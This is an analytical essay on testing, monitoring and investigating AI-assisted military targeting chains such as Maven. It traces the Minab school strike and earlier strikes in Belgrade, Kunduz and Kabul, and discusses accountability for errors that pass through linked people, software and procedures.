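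Monitoring in use is the last method, and the only one that takes place under real conditions. The Pentagon's manual requires a monitoring plan, timely detection of changes in the incoming data, and support for safeguards such as automatic alerts or a return to an earlier version. A sudden rise in the share of trucks that the model labels as launchers might trigger an alert, but a steady error rate that was there from the start would not. Returning to an earlier version is also risky if engineers have since adjusted other modules to the new one.

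Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing the chain beforehand, because it can't catch a wrong strike that everyone records as a success. At 340 strikes a day and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be a wrong strike about every three days. If staff recognised one in ten of them, it would take about a month on average to notice the first, and by then there would have been around ten.

### US testing policy and capacity in 2026

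On paper, American policy recognises the problem. The manual tells testers to evaluate AI models as integrated with one another and with their users, and to consider their combined outcomes. It also requires an independent test dataset that developers never see. But it explicitly excludes generative AI, including the language models now used alongside Maven, until methods for testing it mature.

Responsibility for testing the whole chain is less clear. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, found problems in testing software-intensive weapons and missions that involve more than one military service, and urged the department to look beyond testing tied to individual acquisitions. If each programme office tests its own product, there may be no office responsible for testing the hand-over between two products.

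Rules for updates are also incomplete. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI programme through the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They found that the core guidance gave weak or no direction on when to retrain a model, how to trace its versions and what to do if its performance drifts. Supplementary documents fill some of these gaps, but each programme office has to find and interpret them.

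The pressure to deploy quickly has grown. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of release and lets a new board waive testing rules that are not in law. Running 3,000 end-to-end trials in 30 days would mean 100 a day. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars and ordered standard testing methods, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it named no responsible office and directed no funding. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but by mid-August all three deadlines had passed and none of the three existed.

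The department also has fewer independent testers. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, shows that DOT&E's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 a month later, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 within a year, but there are still nearly four programmes per post, up from three. The reorganisation streamlined some processes, but GAO reports that remaining staff had more work than they could handle, sometimes lacked the expertise for it, and warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

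Fast-track programmes receive particularly little scrutiny. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 were on the office's oversight list, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid tests required by law. Maven, by contrast, is moving to a more permanent status. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that a March memo ordered its conversion into a formal programme by the end of September. A formal programme has a fixed budget and a responsible office, so testers would at least have a specific office to contact.

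There is a reasonable case for approving models quickly, since an outdated model can also miss launchers or mislabel rigs. Kane and Chaudhry sensibly suggest that the Pentagon speed up security approvals, which can take 12 to 18 months, but keep an independent check of whether a model works and repeat it for every version. They want testers to compare the model's accuracy with that of human analysts, try to mislead it, and measure how carefully operators examine its output when working at a realistic pace.

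These checks would clearly be better than relying on vendors' own benchmarks, but they focus on the model and its operator. Testers would still need to run each new version of the model with the modules before and after it. As a practical minimum, they could replay a fixed set of past cases through the old and new chains and examine every nomination that changes. This could fit within 30 days, although it would miss any mistake that both versions make.

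## Tracing real failures back through the chain

Some mistakes will get past every test, and an investigator then has to find out how. Testers follow the chain forwards to look for what might go wrong, while investigators start from the deaths and work backwards, sometimes through decisions staff made years before the strike.

### Working backwards from the harm

Suppose a missile has destroyed the drilling rig and killed its crew of three. The chain's record lists a destroyed launcher, so the investigator first needs outside evidence of what the missile hit and who died, such as photographs, hospital records and witnesses. The investigator then lists every hand-over in reverse order, from the assessment back through the strike order, the nomination and the track to the first label. The list should continue back to the last moment when the information was right, which for an old target entry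 may be ten years before the drone took off.

At each hand-over, the investigator asks what staff could have done to stop the error with what they had at the time. "Opening the video frame in which the crew raised the mast" is a good answer if the frame was on the server and the reviewer had time to look, but "more care" is too vague to be useful.

The investigator can then sort the faults into four kinds:

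- a data fault, where the input was already wrong or out of date
- a model fault, where software received correct input and produced a wrong output
- a person fault, where someone had the information, time and authority to stop the error and didn't
- a rule fault, where the procedure required the wrong action or let people skip the right one

Replaying the case on a copy of the chain helps separate data, model and human errors. If correcting an old database entry removes the nomination, the data fault mattered. If the image model still returns "launcher" after the correction, there is also a model fault. A person's decision is harder to replay because the reviewer now knows the outcome. The investigator can instead mix the file with twenty others and give them all to ten reviewers who haven't heard of the case. If eight reviewers approve the strike, the file or the rules are a more likely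 cause than one careless officer.

In hindsight, every skipped check looks decisive, so the investigator should also examine strikes that hit valid targets. Suppose an officer ignored a warning about old data before the strike on the rig. If staff had ignored the same warning in 45 of 50 correct strikes, ignoring it was normal practice, and punishing one officer would change little. If they had ignored it in only two of the 50, the officer's decision to ignore it needs a closer look.

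### The logs an investigator needs

Most of this is impossible without records from the time. For each nomination, the chain should keep:

- the input and output of every hand-over, with the date of the underlying evidence
- the version and settings of each module, including its cut-off
- what the reviewer's screen showed, what the reviewer opened, and for how long
- each warning, who overrode it and why
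- each correction, and which people and programs received it

Edits to a target entry need to stay on file for as long as the entry exists, because the first mistake may have been made long before the strike. The systems' clocks also have to agree, or nobody can tell whether a correction arrived before or after an approval.

American practice falls well short of this. In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. Airwars calls this the US military's first public statement linking AI to individual strikes. Two years later the military told Airwars that it had no way of knowing whether a given strike had involved AI.

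Armed forces have reasons to limit such logs. A complete record would be valuable to a foreign spy, and reviewers who know that every click may be used in court could become too cautious or move their discussions to the telephone. Restricting access deals with the first problem. The US Air Force offers a model for the second. After a serious aircraft accident, it runs one inquiry that takes confidential testimony to prevent the next accident, and another that gathers evidence for publication and possible legal action.

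### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the school had been on a US target list. No more than about half an hour before the strike, the school had told parents that it was closing. After the first missile, teachers moved some pupils to the prayer room, where the second struck.

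Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead in April, including a fetus, revising an earlier official figure of 168. Several news reports attribute a toll of 168 children and 14 adults to Iranian state media, and US senators have cited at least 175 deaths. Airwars's count is the best of these because outsiders can check it.

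By 11 March the New York Times (2026) had reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible. Nearly everything known about the cause comes from satellite images and from anonymous officials who spoke to news organisations. The table uses these sources to trace the error backwards.

| Hand-over, latest first | What reportedly happened | What could have stopped the error | Kind of fault |
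|---|---|---|---|
| Strike list to attack, February 2026 | No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Watching the site on one school morning | Rule |
| Target database to strike list, shortly before the war | Commanders bypassed warnings to re-verify old intelligence | A block that only a new, dated check could lift | Person and rule |
| Target database to Maven | Some staff expected Maven to flag stale data, and it didn't | A named person or program with the job of checking the data's age | Rule, possibly model |
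| Analyst's finding to target database, 2019 | The analyst recorded it in an unconnected tool | A link between the two, or a duty to correct the database itself | Rule |
| Site to target database, from about 2016 | The entry still described a naval facility | A fresh image at each review | Data |

The school building had once been inside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Air Force Times, Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall separating the school from the base to between 2013 and 2016. A 2018 image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found dozens of photographs of the pupils online and a local business listing. Anyone searching for the site by name or on a map would have had a fair chance of finding the school.

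An American analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a digital tool that did not feed the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and Congress's audit office had flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

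A link between the tools would probably have been the most valuable repair in the table, because it would have corrected the entry for every later user. It would also have helped at other sites. But a mistaken note could spread between connected databases just as easily, so the link should open a review and leave the entry unchanged until someone has looked at the evidence.

The last good chance to catch the error came shortly before the war. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) adds that two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason commanders bypassed the warnings. Senior commanders did not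 want to delay the target lists for the start of the war.

The rules made this apparent human error possible. American doctrine treats target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, as optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it began vetting them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. If the official is right, there was little reason to leave it optional for such a campaign. Compulsory vetting would take time and might let some mobile targets escape, but that risk did not apply to a building that had stood in the same place for over a decade.

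### The September account and the unpublished report

On 19 September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) used the phrase now attached to the case. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, but its account comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, has a headline that goes further than its text, which lists three failures: outdated intelligence, deep cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and overreliance on AI under time pressure.

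According to this account, the Pentagon had cut those staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. TribLive reports that Central Command's spokesman denied having only one person on the mission but gave no other number. A former official told the same outlet that the no-strike lists were already known to be out of date, and that updates stopped after the cuts. A larger team with current lists would have been one of the few parts of the chain that looked for civilians instead of targets, though more staff might still have missed this error.

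The investigation remained unpublished as of 20 September. The Pentagon opened it in March and planned to interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The findings went to Central Command in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that its commander told Congress on 19 May that the process was "coming to an end". Senators demanded the complete, unredacted report in a letter dated 13 July (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said in September that the investigation had been nearly finished for months.

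The assessment step is also in dispute. The US military normally assesses a notable strike in three phases, the third of which draws on all available imagery and intelligence. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that the first two were complete within a week and pointed to US responsibility, but nobody had ordered the third by early July. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a strike. They also said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews, which might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid the same mistake.

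A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase, and that it needed people from outside every agency involved in the strike. This argument has merit because the Defense Intelligence Agency, which normally does the third phase, also runs the database that held the wrong entry. The official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved many layers. Both explanations justify taking time to assign blame, but not keeping the known faults from the people who were still choosing targets. A short notice to recheck every entry older than a certain date could have been sent without first deciding who was at fault.

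### What is known about AI's part

Central Command was using Maven when it struck the school. Bloomberg's sources said that the software had cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes, and that some personnel expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has publicly established whether Maven nominated the school, ranked it or only displayed an entry from an older list. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon about this in March, and Central Command declined to discuss AI's role with the Washington Post.

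The role of the language model Claude is equally unclear. The Decoder reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role. Both could be right if Claude sorted or summarised targets that were already on file. The mistake about the building was years older than the model, so Claude cannot have created it.

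Defense One takes the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. On this view, software that prepares 1,000 targets for a single day creates 1,000 chances to act on an old entry, with no more staff to check them. Suppose one entry in 500 on a target list is a civilian building that nobody has reclassified. An army that strikes one target from the list has a 0.2 per cent chance of hitting such a building. If it strikes 1,000, it should expect to hit two such buildings, and it has an 86 per cent chance of hitting at least one.

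Others blame people. Officials told the New York Times that the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the same view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 it was hard to find people for the work.

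A rough calculation supports this side. If rechecking one building takes half an hour, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or just over four days for ten analysts working twelve-hour shifts. The US had kept a target list for Iran for years, so it could have done much of this checking before the war. But the order for such a large assault reportedly came only in the last days of February, and analysts had to update more entries than the ones that ended up on the first day's list.

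The two views can be reconciled. Commanders decided to strike 1,000 targets in a day and to bypass the warnings, and the software made that feasible. The evidence for an ordinary database and command failure is stronger, because at least one specific report supports each link in it. The evidence that speed made the error more likely is mostly the pace itself and the reported appeal to expediency. Maven's logs could settle much of this. If the warning was on the screen and somebody dismissed it, the fault lies mainly with that person and the rule that allowed it. If Maven copied the entry without the warning, the design of the hand-over is to blame.

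One fault seems specific to the use of software. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", but some of Maven's users apparently believed that the system did identify such deficiencies. It may therefore have been nobody's job to check the data's age, and automation bias would have made that gap harder to notice. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target. The change suggests that such a check was feasible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

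### Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul

An earlier American mistake shows how an error can pass through a chain of mostly human decisions without AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency nearby. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress in July 1999 that officers had estimated the agency's position from its street address with a method unsuited to the purpose. The embassy had moved in 1996, but military and intelligence databases still listed its old address, so the target review found no conflict. An intelligence officer doubted the location and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

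On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired for about half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Central Command's investigation, published in April 2016, found that the crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the no-strike list. The aircraft's data link then failed. After a missile threat forced the plane away from its planned position, the coordinates of the intended building led the crew to an open field, so they chose the hospital, a large building nearby that fitted the verbal description. When the plane moved closer, its targeting system pointed to the right building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target. About a minute before firing, they gave their headquarters the hospital's coordinates. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not realise that the coordinates matched a hospital on it.

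The Kabul drone strike of August 2021 began with a wrong judgement about an aid worker. It was the only one of the three cases in which staff watched the target for hours, but the extra time mostly led them to misread more evidence.

In all these cases somebody had the correct information, but it did not reach the person who could stop the strike. A useful test of what software adds is whether a simple program that compares a target's coordinates with the no-strike list would have caught each mistake.

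| Strike | Where the correct information was | Would the program have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | With people who knew the embassy's new address | No, because the databases had the old address |
| Kunduz, 2015 | On the no-strike list at headquarters | Yes, if it had run on the coordinates that the crew sent |
| Kabul, 2021 | With the aid organisation and its staff | Probably not, because the target was a car |
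| Minab, 2026 | In an unconnected tool and on the school's website | Only if the list included the school |

The program would have worked best in Kunduz, where the data were right but people failed to compare them. In Belgrade it would have falsely reassured its users. Minab is most like Belgrade because both databases had missed a change from years earlier. The embassy in Belgrade had moved, and a naval building in Minab had become a school. Better record-matching software would not have helped in either case without a new source of information, such as a current map.

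Software also changes the scale. The embassy was the only target the CIA itself nominated in the 1999 campaign, whereas the school was one of more than 1,000 targets on a single day. The four cases can't show whether AI raises or lowers the error rate per strike, since each became known because it went badly wrong. But they are evidence against treating long chains of errors as a product of AI.

### The study of Somalia

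A better test would compare many strikes with and without the software. Shabibi (2026) attempts something close to this for Somalia in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, published jointly by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, so Shabibi works from the date the system arrived. Maven came to the Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017, after engineers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The study finds that civilian harm increased when the US introduced AI to its targeting there, and finds no evidence that Maven reduced it.

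The second finding is easier to defend than a claim that Maven caused the increase, because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If each strike had killed the same number of civilians on average, deaths would have risen by 80 per cent between 2017 and 2019 with no change in accuracy. Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, also described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than other American conflicts of the time. Harm would be higher in a conflict with looser rules whether or not the software tried there worked.

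A stronger study would compare civilian deaths per strike between strikes that used Maven and others from the same months under the same rules. The comparison could still mislead if staff used the software for the harder cases. Journalists cannot make it without records of individual strikes, which the US military apparently doesn't keep in a usable form.

The same investigation describes a case from Syria in which software's role is clearer. In October 2019 US forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the village of Barisha. Shabibi, drawing on Katrina Manson's book about Maven, writes that the system detected a vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. According to the survivor, Barakat, the passengers were farm workers on their way home. Two of them died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military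 rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

If this account is right, the image model correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake came afterwards, when nobody established who was in it. Better detection can therefore increase harm even without false detections. If staff wrongly attack one in twenty of the civilian vehicles they notice, software that doubles the number they notice will also double the number they attack, unless the later checks improve.

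### The case that AI reduces civilian harm

Supporters reply that the same detection can reveal civilians whom people would have missed. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this on features that Palantir describes in unpublished documents, such as a shared live picture and tools for people to validate the labels, not on a count of errors. Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, argues that autonomous weapons would be free of the anger, fear and anchoring that distort soldiers' judgement. None of this is a measurement of civilian deaths with and without the software.

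The most persuasive evidence is indirect and comes from the failures. In Kunduz, a few lines of code could have matched the hospital's coordinates to the no-strike list. For Minab, some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target entries with public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. The school had a business listing, so this check would have had a good chance of working.

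Such a program could also save a lot of time. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains five civilian buildings with outdated entries, and the program flags four of them along with 50 valid targets. At half an hour per target, analysts would need 27 hours to check the flagged ones, compared with 500 for the whole list. They would still miss the fifth building, and might look at it less carefully because the program had not flagged it. Public maps also lack detail in many war zones, and an enemy could add a false school to one.

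This is a good argument for building the check, and a military could test it at modest cost by running the program on an old target list whose buildings investigators have since identified, then counting the correct, false and missed warnings. Even a program that passed would reduce harm only if staff acted on its warnings, and according to CNN, the platform used for Iran had already warned them.

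### Responsibility for linked errors

Once a failure has been traced, someone has to decide who is responsible for it. Bo (2025) argues in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that responsibility should follow the linked errors of the whole system, including its people, software and procedures. The argument covers decision support as well as autonomous weapon systems (AWS).

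Bo is replying to Heller. Critics of autonomous weapons fear an accountability gap, in which a weapon does what would be a war crime but nobody has the guilty mind that a conviction requires. Heller answers that the gap already exists, because a soldier who fires at a bus in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank has not committed a crime. Heller argues that new weapons are therefore a problem only if they widen the gap, and expects more accurate machines to make fewer such mistakes.

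Bo objects that the comparison is unsound, because there are few statistics on human targeting errors and an accuracy rate from one sample of data may not hold in the next war. Bo's more fundamental objection is that human and machine errors are hard to separate. People choose the training data, label it and set the target profiles, and the software's output then influences what other people decide. Bo draws on the idea of a forced error, a human mistake that earlier parts of the system made inevitable. If a reviewer has one minute and sees only the label "launcher", approving a strike on the rig is arguably a forced error.

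Without such an analysis, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the event. Bo cites aviation research that found control moved to automated systems over the years while responsibility stayed with the pilot. In targeting, civilians can also die without anyone considering themselves at fault, because each participant can point to somebody else, the commander to the intelligence and the analyst to the commander.

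Bo expects three parts of criminal law to need rethinking. Courts would have to decide who carries out an attack when software nominates the target, and whether programmers or legal reviewers can take part in it. Crimes of omission, such as a failure to supervise, would become more important as people move into oversight roles. Judges would need to rely more on whether someone could foresee the risk, since a design choice may lead to a death years later, through a model that nobody can fully explain.

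The main difficulty is that criminal guilt is personal. A finding that a whole system failed could let every individual off, and Bo warns that accountability may become so diffuse that it disappears. The argument includes no method for a court to weigh one link against another. It is more directly useful for investigators, who can name a fault without convicting anyone, and for applying a state's duties to compensate victims and correct its procedures.

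In the Minab case, the analyst who recorded the change in 2019 seems to have noticed what everyone else missed. Punishing the crew that launched the missiles would make little sense if they received only coordinates. Bo's approach focuses on the people who left the databases unconnected, made vetting optional and cut the civilian-harm staff. Existing theories of responsibility may already cover the commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings. Heller's exemption for accidents covers an operator who did not suspect a malfunction, but a commander who dismisses a warning about old intelligence has reason to be suspicious.

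The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Such a failure is a breach by the state, which is easier to establish than a crime. A commander who knew that the data were old did not necessarily know that the building was a school. At present, Bo notes, war crimes of this kind require direct intent, so a conviction would be difficult even if every report about the warnings is true. If courts move towards the knowledge-based and risk-based standards that Bo expects, the outcome would depend on what the commander learned from the warning and how much time the commander had to act on it.
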